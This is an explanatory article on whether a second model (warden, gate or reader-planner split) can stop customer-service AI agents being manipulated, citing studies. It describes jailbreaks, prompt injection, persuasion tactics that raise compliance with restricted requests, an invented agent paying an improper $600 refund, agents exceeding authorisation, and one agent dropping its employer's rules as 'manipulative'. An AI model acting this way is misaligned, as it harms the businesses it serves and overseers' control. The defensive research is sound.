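# Can a second model stop an AI agent from being talked into contradictory or costly actions?

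## How an acting model is manipulated, and where a second model can stand

A large language model is a program that continues text by predicting, from the text so far, which word or piece of a word is likely to come next. A chat model is a language model trained to answer people. It becomes an AI agent when its answers can also trigger actions, such as paying out money, placing orders or deleting files. Businesses now use agents for customer service, and some customers try to talk them into doing things the business has forbidden. Engineers have proposed guarding the model that acts, the acting model, with a second model that warns it, approves its actions or reads text for it. Whether such a guard helps depends on how the agent goes wrong.

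### What an agent reads

An agent works from instructions, a conversation and a set of tools. The business writes the instructions, usually a page or more of ordinary prose about the job and the rules, and the customer never sees them. The tools are operations that the model can trigger in other software. The software developer Simon Willison (2023) describes the usual mechanism in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*. The model writes a line in an agreed format, such as "refund, order 4417, $150". Ordinary code scans the model's output for that format, runs the operation, and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. Anything that leads the model to write that line therefore in effect triggers the refund, even though the model has no direct access to the payment system.

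All of this reaches the model as one stream of text. Developers label each passage with its source (the business's instructions, the user or a tool). The labels also rank the passages. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) explains that the business's instructions should outrank a user's message, and that the model should treat text returned by a tool, such as a web page, as information rather than as instructions. Training teaches the model to respect this ranking, and no separate mechanism enforces it. Ye and colleagues examined the internal states of several models and found that the models judge who is speaking largely by how a passage sounds, even when the label gives a different source.

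In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C similarly concludes that prompt injection may never be completely fixed. The article compares it with an attack on databases. Programs query databases in a language called SQL, and for years attackers slipped SQL commands into web forms that expected a name or an address. Programmers fixed this with queries that keep commands and data in separate slots, so the database never runs the data as a command. A language model has no such slots and only predicts the next token, or piece of text.

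### A refund that goes wrong

In an invented example, a shop's agent can look up orders, issue refunds and ship replacements. The shop instructs it to please customers and protect the margin. It also gives the agent two plain rules: no refund may exceed the price paid, and a customer can get a refund or a replacement but not both. A customer with a $150 order writes that the item arrived broken, that a manager promised $600 by phone, and that the shop must pay within ten minutes.

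The agent offers a replacement, which costs the shop less than cash, and books the shipment. The customer replies that the manager promised money and that seven minutes remain. The agent pays the $600. Nothing in the conversation prompts it to cancel the shipment, so the replacement goes out too. The shop has taken in $150, paid out $600 and given up two items, and each step served one of the two goals in the agent's instructions.

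Researchers build their tests from very similar material. *TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sets up a simulated shop with a written policy, a database and 33 tools. Simulated customers press the shop's agent with urgency, claims of authority, approvals from an earlier agent and demands for a manager. The policy expressly forbids every outcome these customers want, so an agent that gives way has broken a rule it could read.

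### Persuasion, urgency and goals that conflict

Persuasion is any attempt to change what someone believes or does. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, divide it into two kinds. Rational persuasion offers relevant facts and sound reasons that the other party can examine. Manipulation bypasses that examination by exploiting biases or misrepresenting the facts. A customer who sends a photograph of the broken item is using rational persuasion, and one who invents a manager's promise is manipulating. Akbulut and colleagues study models that influence people, but the distinction also applies when people influence a model, as long as it describes the customer's conduct and assumes nothing about the model's inner life. It is hard to apply from inside a chat, because a real promise and an invented one can be worded identically, and the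 model can distinguish them only by checking a record outside the conversation.

Urgency framing presses for a quick decision by claiming a deadline, a scarcity or an emergency. Akbulut and colleagues track a false sense of urgency or scarcity as one of eight manipulative cues, but some deadlines are real, and an agent that ignored all of them would serve honest customers badly. A ten-minute deadline leaves ample time for a model that answers in seconds, but it gives the agent a reason to skip a slow step, such as asking the manager whether the promise exists.

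Conflicting objectives are instructions or goals that no single action can satisfy together. *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (Nakash, Kour and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard case in customer service, where the agent must refuse requests that break the refund rules while remaining helpful and natural to talk to. Even an honest customer with a broken item creates a conflict, because the shop wants both to please the customer and to protect its margin, and the agent isn't told which goal comes first. A manipulator can then appeal to whichever goal helps them get what they want.

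### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

The pressure can come from the person in the conversation or from material the agent reads. The customer's demand for $600 is a jailbreak, a message a user sends to get a model to do what its rules forbid. Prompt injection places instructions in material such as an email, a web page or a document, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. David C gives the example of a CV with a hidden instruction for a recruiter's system to approve the candidate. The shop would face prompt injection if its agent opened an attached repair report that contained an instruction to give a larger refund.

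Writers use "prompt injection" in different ways. Willison (2024) complained that people keep using it to mean jailbreaking. His own definitions, reproduced in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, describe injection as exploiting the joining of a developer's trusted instructions to untrusted input, and jailbreaking as attacking the model's safety training. Under his definitions and David C's, a customer's own chat message can count as injection. Fast Company's *No, McDonald's AI bot didn't go rogue* also applies the term to users who talk a company's bot out of its role.

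Sorting cases by who is manipulating the agent is more useful for choosing a guard, because it shows which sources the guard can trust. A coding assistant can generally trust its user but must be suspicious of the web pages it reads. A shop's agent must be suspicious of its user as well.

### Costly and contradictory actions

A costly action loses the business money or data, or commits it to a promise that can bind it before any money moves. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) reports that courts, regulators and insurers are making businesses pay for policies their chatbots invented. Hindustan Times' *Internet mocks business owner for using AI after chatbot gives 80% discount* describes a Reddit post by a British shop owner. He wrote that a customer had bargained his chatbot up from a 25% discount to 80%, placed an order of more than £8,000, and threatened to sue when he tried to cancel.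 The story rests on his account.

A contradictory action breaks an earlier commitment or a rule. The replacement and the $600 refund contradict each other, since a refund undoes the sale and a replacement fulfils it. They also break both of the shop's rules. An action can be contradictory without being costly, or the reverse. A commitment can also conflict with a rule. If a manager had really promised the $600, paying it would keep the commitment but break a rule, and refusing would do the opposite.

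Agents also do damage when nobody is manipulating them. The AI company Anthropic keeps a log of such incidents with Claude Code, its programming agent. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an Anthropic article, mentions one in which the agent misread an instruction and deleted shared copies of code. The article gives four reasons for dangerous actions: too much eagerness, honest error, prompt injection, and a model pursuing a goal of its own. The list omits users who talk the agent into such actions, which makes sense for a tool whose user is also its owner, but those users are the main problem for a shop.

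### Three places for a second model

An adviser, or warden, reads the conversation and sends private warnings. *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) tested a second model that followed every message between a possibly manipulative AI and its target, which was a person in one study and another model in the other. After each message from the AI, the warden either sent the target a private note or stayed silent. The warden could not see the AI's private reasoning, speak to the AI or block anything. In the shop, the acting model is the target. After the customer's first message, the adviser might write that nothing on file supports the manager's promise and that the deadline looks like pressure. The acting model can still pay after reading this.

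A gate, which must approve a proposed action before other software carries it out, has more power and usually sees less. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes auto mode as the standard setting on several of its plans. This mode sends riskier commands to a second model that sees only the user's messages and the commands. Anthropic removes the acting model's prose so that it cannot sway the gate toward a bad decision, and removes tool results because planted instructions arrive through them. If the gate refuses, the acting model receives the reason and may look for a safer way. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in total, the system stops and calls a human.

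In the shop, the gate would receive "refund $600, order 4417" and could stop the payment. But Anthropic's gate treats the user's messages as evidence of what the owner wants. If the shop used that gate unchanged, the gate would treat the customer's claim that a manager approved $600 as evidence of what the shop wants. The shop's gate therefore needs to check the request against the shop's own information, at least the price paid and the refund rules. It also needs the record of the replacement already booked, because without it a correct refund of $150 would look harmless even though it contradicts the shipment.

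The reader-planner split ensures that no model both reads untrusted text and has access to tools. In Willison's design, a "quarantined" model reads the untrusted text, a "privileged" model uses the tools, and ordinary software called the controller passes data between them. If the user asks for a summary of an email, the controller fetches the email and stores it under a label. The privileged model asks for a summary of whatever is stored under that label. The quarantined model writes the summary, and the controller stores it under a second label and shows it to the user. The privileged model sees only the labels. The one exception is that the quarantined model may return an answer from a fixed list after the controller checks that the answer is on the list.

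Willison wrote about a personal assistant with a trusted user, so a shop has to treat its customers as untrusted instead. The reader model would read the customer's whole story and return "refund request". The planner would see only those two words and the order record, and would propose at most $150 because the promise and the ten minutes never reached it. Neither model can veto the other. The protection comes from limiting what each can see and do, though a customer who lies about the damage may still get the request put in the wrong category.

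A system can combine these arrangements. Auto mode has a scanner in front of its gate that acts as a kind of adviser, adding a warning when a tool result looks like a hijacking attempt.

### Counting a check's mistakes

A check can mistakenly allow a harmful action or block a harmless one. Suppose the shop's agent proposes 200 actions in a week, 20 of them harmful, and the gate decides as follows.

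| | Gate blocks | Gate allows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions | 17 | 3 | 20 |
| Harmless actions | 9 | 171 | 180 |

The miss rate is the share of harmful actions that the gate lets through, here 3 of 20, or 15%. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless actions that it blocks, here 9 of 180, or 5%. Anthropic reports them as the false-negative rate and the false-positive rate. The two rates need to be read together, because a gate that blocked everything would have a miss rate of zero but a false-alarm rate of 100%. Even with a false-alarm rate of 5%, about a third of the actions this gate blocked (9 of 26) were harmless, because harmless actions are much more common than harmful ones.

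The attack success rate is a separate figure, the share of attempted manipulations that achieve their aim. To succeed against a gated agent, an attempt must persuade the acting model and then get past the gate. If 40 of 100 attempts persuade the acting model and the gate misses 15% of the resulting actions, 6 attempts succeed. This calculation assumes the gate misses these actions as often as any others. An adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and changes the attack until it works, tries to produce actions that the gate misses more often.

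An adviser doesn't block actions, so its mistakes show up only in what the acting model does next. Wachowiak and colleagues therefore counted how often the manipulative AI succeeded with and without the warden, and how often the warden disrupted an honest AI's work. Hashemi Rad and colleagues check for both kinds of error in a single test. Their agent fails if it uses a forbidden tool or if the shop's records end up different from what the permitted actions would have produced. An agent that correctly refused the $600 but did not give the customer the ordinary refund would fail.

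### The competing proposals

Developers disagree about where to put the protection. Some would train the acting model itself to keep to its rules under pressure, which would leave a second model little to do. Wachowiak and colleagues would add a model that watches the conversation and gives warnings, leaving the decision to whoever receives them. Anthropic's engineers check the action before it runs and keep most of the persuasive text away from the checker. Willison would never let strangers' text reach the model that holds the tools. In *Build zero-trust AI agents with Google's Agent Development Kit*, two Google employees, Saboo and Dong (2026), call written instructions "soft constraints" and would set the refund limit in ordinary code outside the model. Advocates of human approval would also require a person's signature on the largest payments.

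## The case for making the single model harder to persuade

In the invented shop, the acting model could see the price paid and both refund rules, and it still wrote the line that paid out $600. On one view, the acting model is therefore what should be fixed, because adding a guard leaves its fault in place, and a model that followed the rules it could read wouldn't need a guard. With a guard, the shop also pays for another model call on every message or every action, customers wait while it runs, and false alarms affect people with genuine complaints. And because the guard is also a language model, trained on much the same human writing, a story that persuades the acting model may persuade the guard too.

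The strength of this case depends on how easily current models can be persuaded, and on whether changes to the model itself make it much harder to persuade.

### How far persuasion moves a model

In *Call Me A Jerk*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) ran 28,000 conversations with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model then about a year old. They made two requests that it is trained to refuse: to insult the user, and to explain how to make restricted substances. They took seven principles of persuasion from the psychologist Robert Cialdini, a co-author, and wrote a persuasive request and a matching plain one for each. The model complied with 33.3% of the plain requests and 72.0% of the persuasive ones.

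Two of the principles resemble what the shop's customer did. When the user claimed that a famous AI developer had promised the model's help, the model delivered the insult 72% of the time, compared with 32% when the user attributed the promise to someone who knew nothing about AI. When the user gave the model 60 seconds to help, it complied 85% of the time, compared with 13% when it had unlimited time. These effects are large, but an insult the user asked for harms nobody, so there was little reason for the model to refuse.

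The researchers now call that study preliminary. Their follow-up, *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026), tested Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, all set to reason before answering. They dropped the insult request and asked only for help in making one of six regulated substances. They ran 500 conversations for every combination of model, substance, persuasion principle and wording, 126,000 in total. Persuasion raised full or partial compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%. Claimed authority raised it from 25% to 35%, and scarcity, which includes a shortage of time, raised it from 54% to 63%. Getting the model to agree to a milder request first had the largest effect, raising compliance from 47% to 83%. Compliance rose in all 21 pairings of a model with a principle, and the rise was statistically significant in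 19.

The researchers picked substances for which the models neither always refused nor always complied, so the 35.3% isn't an everyday failure rate. The more useful figure is the rise of 16 percentage points, which is well below the earlier study's rise of almost 40. Knowledge at Wharton's *How Basic Persuasion Can Bypass AI Safeguards* presents this as good news about newer models. Some of the improvement may be real, but the earlier study also used an easier request and a model without reasoning, so the two figures don't show how much of the drop came from better models. The three newer models are also the lighter ones in their makers' ranges.

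Meincke and colleagues speculate that models' susceptibility to persuasion comes from training. Human writing is full of people deferring to experts and keeping to earlier commitments, and the people who later rate a model's answers reward politeness and cooperation. If they are right, training is the natural place to fix the problem. Their explanation also weakens the case for using another company's model as a guard, since persuasion shifted models from three companies in the same direction.

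### Urgency and authority when money is at stake

None of those conversations involved spending. In several 2026 experiments that put money at stake, an unsupported claim of urgency often had little effect.

Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured how much sales claims are worth in money. They showed a model two matched products, added one sentence of sales talk to one of them, and raised that product's price until the model recommended it only half the time. The price difference at that point was the sentence's value. A claim that few were left in stock was worth at most 2% of the price for any of the six models. At equal prices, GPT-4o recommended the scarce product 95% of the time, so the claim could decide between equally priced products but did little to sell a more expensive one. Claude Sonnet chose the scarce product in only 19% of trials.

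Expert endorsements were worth more, though the amount varied by model. For headphones, it ranged from 1.6% of the price with Claude Sonnet to 19.8% with GPT-4o, or about $26 on a $130 pair. GPT-4o also gave some weight to relevance. For a coffee machine, a recommendation from audio experts was worth only 1.9%, while one from experts in the right field was worth 21.6%. As Buecheler and colleagues point out, an endorsement can carry information, so paying extra for it isn't necessarily a mistake. The models they tested also chose between two product cards in a single reply, without anyone pressing them.

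*Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026) reports that negotiating agents closed more deals when they received a short, vague reminder at every turn to act with urgency than when they received an exact countdown. The wording of a deadline can therefore affect an agent more than the time it has left. However, the experimenters supplied the reminder, so the result doesn't show that an opponent's false deadline would work as well.

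In *A Push Down the Mountain* (2026), a counterparty repeatedly asked a simulated trading agent to trade in a particular direction, with no deadline involved. The agent went along with 3 of 60 neutral requests, 15 of 60 that stressed a loss and 20 of 60 that stressed blame. Simulated client losses rose from $0.76 million with neutral requests to $2.81 million with requests that stressed blame. Each set of 60 requests came from only ten runs, so the rates are imprecise, but the agent clearly went along more often when requests stressed a loss or blame.

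Simple requests from people other than the user had the largest effects. In *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, Lia and Roy Dipta (2026) gave agents from 16 models everyday tasks across nine simulated apps. In one condition, they planted a message in which someone else contradicted the user's instructions, for example by redirecting a payment or changing a quantity. The agents then failed, on average, 42.2% of the tasks they had completed without the message. Gemini 3.8 Flash failed 73.3%. The stronger models did worse than average, failing about 55%, so waiting for more capable models may not solve this problem. The manager's promise in the shop is a similar claim, since it matters only if the agent accepts that someone else can change the rules.

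Some recent models resist crude pressure. *AgentPhishing* (2026) tested agents that handle email. Agents running on Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.4 detected every attack that relied on plain authority and urgency, and complied with none. GPT-5.4 complied more often when the attack appealed to consistency with earlier commitments, the same principle that had the largest effect in the 2026 study by Meincke and colleagues. A shop customer can build such a history through legitimate requests. Hashemi Rad and colleagues had simulated customers complete an unrelated, legitimate task before trying to manipulate a retail agent, and this raised the agent's failure rate by a further 17.01% on average across six models.

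### Sceptical instructions and training

The simplest remedy is to add a sentence to the agent's instructions telling it to resist persuasion. Huang, Kwak and An (2026) compared this with training in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs*. They asked six models yes-or-no questions about general facts, medicine and hate speech, then argued for the wrong answer for up to four rounds. The sceptical instruction told the model to keep correct answers despite persuasive arguments. For the training, they gave each model 400 examples on which it had earlier given way, and taught it to identify the rhetorical tactic and keep its answer. The figures below show the share of questions on which persuasion did not turn a correct answer into a wrong one.

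| Model | No remedy | Sceptical instruction | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 60.1% | 95.0% | 98.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 35.7% | 72.1% | 79.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 33.1% | 59.5% | 63.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 39.2% | 41.8% | 41.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.1% | 39.2% | 13.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9.1% | 24.5% | 11.5% |

The single sentence produced most of the improvement. Training improved on it by a few points for three models and did worse than it for the other three. The larger Llama model hardly changed even after training on its own failures. These results are weak evidence of what a large developer could achieve, since 400 examples is very little training. The training methods also differed between models. GPT-4o mini was trained through OpenAI's own service, while the others were trained with a lighter method that adjusts a small set of added values and leaves the original model unchanged.

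Asking models to state their confidence with each answer also often made them easier to persuade. Huang and colleagues tried this on the theory that people who restate a belief hold it more firmly, but resistance fell in 12 of 18 combinations of model and subject. Anyone who writes a sceptical instruction therefore has to test it on the model that will use it.

These results are encouraging for the shop, but indirect. The models are mostly small and now old, and they were tested on whether they kept their answers to factual questions when challenged. A refund agent, by contrast, has to decide what to do about a claim it often can't check.

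### When a model resists too much

The test is also limited because the persuader always argued for the wrong answer, so a model that never changed its mind would have scored 100%. Huang and colleagues checked that the trained models still knew the facts, but they did so before the arguing began, so the check could not detect stubbornness.

A shop needs an agent that can be corrected. If the agent misreads an order date and refuses a valid refund, it should change its decision when the customer points out the mistake. Current training doesn't reliably teach agents when to give way. In *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025), a casual but confident objection got models to change their answers 84.5% of the time, but changes for the better outnumbered changes for the worse by only 17.1 percentage points. The models were responding largely to the objection's confidence. If training merely teaches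 a model to discount confident objections, it will reject those of the customer who is right about the date as well as those of the one who invented a manager.

An agent can also become suspicious of its own employer's instructions. *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) reproduces a reply from a support agent that had been told, in stern language about violations, to offer a customer alternatives before a refund. The agent took this wording for prompt injection, said it would ignore the "manipulative instructions", and skipped the offers. It still kept to its $500 limit and passed the $899 request to a colleague in billing. Some readers will sympathise with the agent because the customer had paid for a feature that didn't work, but a business can't depend on an agent that drops a rule because the rule sounds pushy. The earlier finding by Ye and colleagues,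 that models judge who is speaking largely by how a passage sounds, would help explain the mistake.

Hashemi Rad and colleagues built a score to catch agents that are too suspicious of honest requests. They pair each manipulation with similar requests that the policy allows, and give an agent credit for refusing the manipulation in proportion to its success with the allowed requests. An agent that refuses a false $600 claim but completes only half of the matching honest requests earns half the credit. They then tested two added defences, which reduced failures under attack by only 8.35% to 9.41% on average and did not consistently improve the paired score. Advocates of the single model can fairly cite this as evidence that additions to an agent help little, but the same score would also penalize a model that training had made too suspicious.

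### Longer reasoning before acting

Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. In principle, this lets an agent look up the rule and notice that a deadline is a poor reason to skip a check. Meincke and colleagues found that persuasion still worked on three models with reasoning switched on, but they did not test the same models with it off, so we can't tell from their study how much the reasoning helped.

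*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) comes closer to an answer. It ran four models at two levels of reasoning effort on 286 tasks, with three kinds of software connecting the models to their tools. In 19.2% of delegated tasks, the agents went beyond what their principal, the person they were acting for, had authorised. More reasoning had no consistent effect on that rate. Ordinary situational pressure led to more overstepping than malicious injections did, which suggests that a model trained only to spot attackers would miss much of the problem. Asking the principal before finishing the task could help. The shop's agent could also have asked its principal when it heard about the manager's promise.

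Reasoning can also reduce one weakness while increasing another. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) tested six leading models that operate a computer through its screen. With reasoning, the agents were less inclined to accept a preselected option but more influenced by cues about what other people do, perhaps because such cues gave them a plausible reason to use in their reasoning.

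Training a model to reason about manipulation gives better results. In *UserLM-R1*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models to play customers who could stand up to pushy sales agents. They wrote 220 test dialogues containing tricks such as false urgency, hidden costs and invented authorities, and had GPT-4o grade the replies. One score measures whether the simulated customer spots the trap and takes back the initiative. Qwen3-32B scored 43.0 out of 100 without reasoning and 52.9 with it. After training on worked examples of strategic reasoning, then practice with rewards for good replies, it reached 74.5. The researchers designed both the training and the test around the same idea of a good reply, so someone using an unfamiliar trick might succeed more often than the scores imply.

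### Recognising a trick and accepting it anyway

Better judgement alone would not prevent a failure in one of Zhang and colleagues' dialogues. A sales agent offers a 999-yuan product for 99 yuan, says that two places are left, and sets a midnight deadline. DeepSeek-R1, playing the customer, writes in its reasoning that "this sales pitch is way too obvious", but then accepts on the grounds that 99 yuan is not much to lose. Zhang and colleagues call this a recognition-action gap.

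It is a single exchange, and the model was playing someone enthusiastic who likes a bargain, so it may have accepted to stay in character. In another dialogue, the same model acted on its suspicion and questioned an item the seller had slipped into a repair bill. Meincke and colleagues also saw models note in their reasoning that a user was trying to flatter them, but they don't report how often those models went on to comply. The evidence shows that a model can suspect manipulation and still comply, but not how often this happens.

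The gap is possible because an agent's reasoning is only more text for it to continue from, which makes some continuations more likely without ruling any out. The shop's agent could write that the ten-minute deadline looks like pressure and then write the refund line, and the software would still pay the $600.

This is one argument for moving the judgement into a separate component with a veto. Once that component has blocked a payment, nothing the acting model writes can release it. A component that only advises doesn't give the same protection, because the acting model can write that a warning is correct and then make the payment anyway.

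Defenders of the single model can reasonably reply that training can narrow the gap too. Zhang and colleagues also scored how well each reply followed from the reasoning before it, and their training raised the larger model's score from 80.1 to 92.6. That might be enough for an agent that handles small refunds. But some replies still depart from the reasoning, and a single one could cause a serious loss if the agent has access to larger sums. Closing the gap requires a verdict that the software must follow. The model giving that verdict need not be cleverer than the acting model, since DeepSeek-R1 had already reached the right verdict in the bargain dialogue.

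## The case for a second model that watches and warns

The case for using a warden is that its warnings change many decisions. In the most direct test of this so far, Wachowiak and colleagues found that private warnings cut the success of manipulation by more than half, whether the target was a person or another model. However, a warden cannot block anything, so it cannot reliably protect a model that recognises a trick and accepts it anyway.

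The warden has no veto because its designers wanted to protect people without taking decisions away from them. A shop has no such reason to preserve its refund agent's independence, so it would judge a warden by how much loss it prevents and how much honest business it disrupts.

### One turn with a warden

In the hostile conversations, the adversary is always a language model with a hidden goal, such as getting the target to hire the weaker of two candidates. In each turn, the adversary writes, the warden sends its note or stays silent, and the target replies. After the last turn, the target has to choose.

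The warden is an off-the-shelf model with less than a page of instructions. It is supposed to step in when it sees false urgency, impersonated authority, appeals to guilt, suspicious claims, pressure that grows after a refusal, attempts to skip a procedure, or signs that the target is giving way. It is supposed to stay silent when a request looks routine, when the target is coping, or when it would only be speculating. Each note rates the risk as medium or high and adds two or three sentences, including one concrete action. When the target is a model, its own instructions describe the warden as a security adviser and leave the final decision to the target.

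In the shop, a warden that saw only the conversation could not detect that the customer had invented the manager's promise, but it could recommend asking which manager made it.

### Results with people

Wachowiak and colleagues recruited 120 people online and took each through four scenarios. In two, picked at random, the AI was honest and helpful. Some participants had a warden throughout and others had none. The adversary was Gemini 3 Flash, and the warden was the older and weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash.

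The adversary got the decision it wanted 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% of the time with one. The effect varied by scenario.

| Scenario | What the adversary wanted | Fall in its success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | The fund with the highest broker's fee | 45 points |
| File access | Access to all the participant's personal files | 39 points |
| Board pitch | The riskier of two business plans | 38 points |
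| Hiring | The weaker candidate | 19 points (not statistically significant) |

Each scenario had only about 60 hostile conversations, split between people with and without a warden, so the hiring result is consistent with either a smaller benefit or none. Manipulation may also be harder to detect in hiring, because honest and dishonest advisers both discuss the two candidates' strengths, whereas a website assistant that requests every personal file is plainly asking for too much. A $600 refund on a $150 order is more like the website request, because the amount is clearly excessive.

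The warden also did some harm. When the AI was honest, participants with a warden reached the right decision 8.6 percentage points less often. In the hiring scenario, the warden too often flagged ordinary discussion of the candidates as steering. In the investment scenario, it cast suspicion on honest advice to go for the best average return, which encouraged participants who already wanted to avoid the worst case to stick with that preference. The harm was milder in the file-access scenario, because people who refused a justified request usually offered something narrower, such as uploading only the files the assistant needed. In the board pitch, the warden moved people towards the better plan even when the AI was honest.

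The adversary's 65.4% probably includes some people who would have chosen the same option anyway, and there is no way to tell how many because nobody made the decisions without an AI. The difference between the two groups is more reliable, but Wachowiak and colleagues can't yet separate the effect of what the notes said from that of having a warden at all, which may have put people on their guard.

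### Results when the target is a model

A shop's acting model is closer to the targets in COAX-Bench, a set of simulations that Wachowiak and colleagues released with the human study. It has 14 scenarios, each lasting eight turns in these tests. In one, an impostor asks a gatekeeper for classified files. In another, a sales representative pushes a nonprofit to upgrade from a $700 plan to a $1,200 plan it doesn't need. In a third, a senior physician presses a hospital administrator to prioritize a board member's spouse over other patients. The researchers used seven families of models, with the strongest in each as the adversary and the weakest as the target.

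When the targets were models, adversaries succeeded in 34.7% of conversations without a warden and 12.3% with one. Good outcomes with honest agents fell by 14.8 points, a larger loss than when the targets were people. Wachowiak and colleagues found that models facing an adversary followed the warden's advice very closely, and in most scenarios much more closely than people did. If models followed its advice as closely when it was wrong, that would explain the larger loss.

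Stronger wardens helped only slightly more than weaker ones. The adversary's success rate was 13.5% with a warden no more capable than the target, 12.8% with a moderately capable one, and 10.8% with one as capable as the adversary. Only the difference between the weakest and strongest wardens was statistically significant. A small, cheap model provided most of the benefit, which would keep costs down for a business.

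The warden also reduced the differences between targets. The researchers gave each target a personality in its instructions. Without a warden, adversaries succeeded between 24.5% and 50% of the time, depending on the personality, and adding one narrowed that range to between 9.9% and 16%. Businesses also tell their agents what manner to adopt, so a warden might offset some of the risk of telling an agent to be obliging.

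### Specific warnings and general suspicion

A business could instead tell the acting model to be suspicious, which requires no extra model calls. Wachowiak and colleagues also tested this, with a sceptical prompt that told the target to look out for urgency, claims of authority, guilt and flattery, to ask whether claims were verifiable, and to delay doubtful requests rather than grant them. They compared the prompt with seven small wardens, using the three most successful adversaries and the three most easily manipulated targets. The prompt performed nearly as well as the wardens, and several of them, but not all, beat it. Two of the wardens, Claude Haiku 4.5 and the very small Gemma 3 4B, struck the best balance between stopping adversaries and leaving honest agents alone.

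The prompt and the warden's instructions list many of the same warning signs, so the wardens' advantage probably comes from applying them to a particular message at the right moment. A test in the appendix supports this. Some wardens could only send a fixed notice that there was a risk, with no explanation. Adversaries succeeded 23 points less often when the warden could write a full note than when it could only send the notice. Telling a model that someone is manipulating it therefore seems to help much less than also telling it how, and what to do next. The researchers have not yet repeated this test with people.

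A shop should therefore compare a warden with a well-written sceptical instruction, rather than with no safeguard. The same instruction helped some models much more than others in the tests by Huang and colleagues, so a shop should first try the instruction on its own acting model and pay for a warden only if it does better.

### When a warden pays

A warden saves money in hostile conversations and loses some in honest ones, so its value depends on how common each kind is. Suppose it lowers the success rate of manipulation by *a* percentage points and the rate of good outcomes by *b* points. Suppose also that one successful manipulation costs as much as *k* lost good outcomes. If a share *h* of conversations is hostile, the warden's benefit is proportional to *h* × *k* × *a* and its cost to (1 − *h*) × *b*. It breaks even when

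*h* = *b* / (*b* + *k* × *a*)

In the simulations, Wachowiak and colleagues put *a* at 22.3 and *b* at 14.8. With people, *a* was 35.0 and *b* was 8.6. The table gives the share of conversations that must be hostile for the warden to be worth using, ignoring the cost of running it.

| Cost of a manipulation, in lost good outcomes | Simulation | People |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 20% |
| 10 | 6% | 2% |
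| 100 | 0.7% | 0.2% |

Few shops have a customer base that is 40% manipulators, so a warden makes sense only where a successful manipulation costs much more than a spoiled honest conversation. At the simulated rates, a warden in a shop with 1,000 conversations, 20 of them hostile, would prevent four or five manipulations and spoil about 145 good outcomes. To break even, each prevented manipulation would have to save as much as about 33 spoiled outcomes cost. If each one saved the $450 that the customer in the example received beyond a proper refund, the warden would save money overall only if a spoiled outcome cost less than about $14. A warden is much easier to justify for an agent that can sign contracts or delete a company's records.

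These figures may understate how well a warden would do in practice. The honest conversations in the simulations covered the same sensitive decisions as the hostile ones, whereas many of a shop's customers just want to know where their parcel is, and a warden has little reason to comment on that. *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (2026) reports on a detector tested on 76 harmless conversations that were written to open like scams. The detector raised a false alarm in 5 of them (6.6%), which the paper treats as a realistic upper limit for everyday use. Because the sample is small, the true rate for such conversations could be anywhere from about 3% to 14%. A false alarm also does less damage than a lost outcome if it only leads the agent to look something up, so a shop could get more from a warden if its notes recommended checking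 the records instead of refusing.

### Other experiments with live warnings

Other teams have tested live warnings with people, using different scenarios and different kinds of warden. The effects were in the same direction but varied widely in size.

In *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026), 150 people planned a trip and researched a work presentation with a chatbot that flattered them, favored one brand or slipped in topics they hadn't raised. A separate model checked every turn, and when it detected one of these tactics, a cartoon dog on the screen barked. Participants with no help followed the chatbot's steering 71.7% of the time, compared with 53.7% for those who got a warning they could dismiss. Half of the first group chose a more expensive, lower-rated hotel, compared with 13% of the second. Three other versions, one that required a written reply to each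 warning and two that briefed people on the tactics beforehand, did not differ significantly from no help. With 30 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed small effects.

The warnings didn't make participants better at identifying manipulation. Participants could flag any message they found suspicious, but across all the groups, 80% flagged none of the manipulative ones. The dismissable warnings still changed participants' choices. Measuring how often a target recognises manipulation is therefore a poor substitute for measuring what the target does.

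The largest effect comes from an experiment in which the warnings drew on perfect information. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had 488 people seek advice from a chatbot that was secretly pushing a harmful view. People moved 15.3 points towards that view on a 100-point scale without warnings, but only 3.3 points when manipulative messages were labelled and explanations were available on request, a reduction of 78%. The chatbot had to choose its tactic before writing each message, and the labels came from this plan, which a real warden has no access to.

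Smith and colleagues tried to produce the labels from the text alone but failed. A model asked to identify the tactics and hidden motives in 100 messages agreed with human readers barely more often than chance, and two human readers agreed with each other only moderately. The human readers who checked the chatbot in Poonsiriwong and colleagues' study agreed much better, probably because its tactics were cruder than those of Smith and colleagues' chatbot, which had been made subtler after early testers saw through it. The 78% is therefore best read as what warnings could achieve if detection were perfect.

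Neither experiment gave participants an honest chatbot for comparison, so neither can be used to estimate *b* in the break-even formula. The only estimate of *b* still comes from Wachowiak and colleagues.

### How well small models detect a lie

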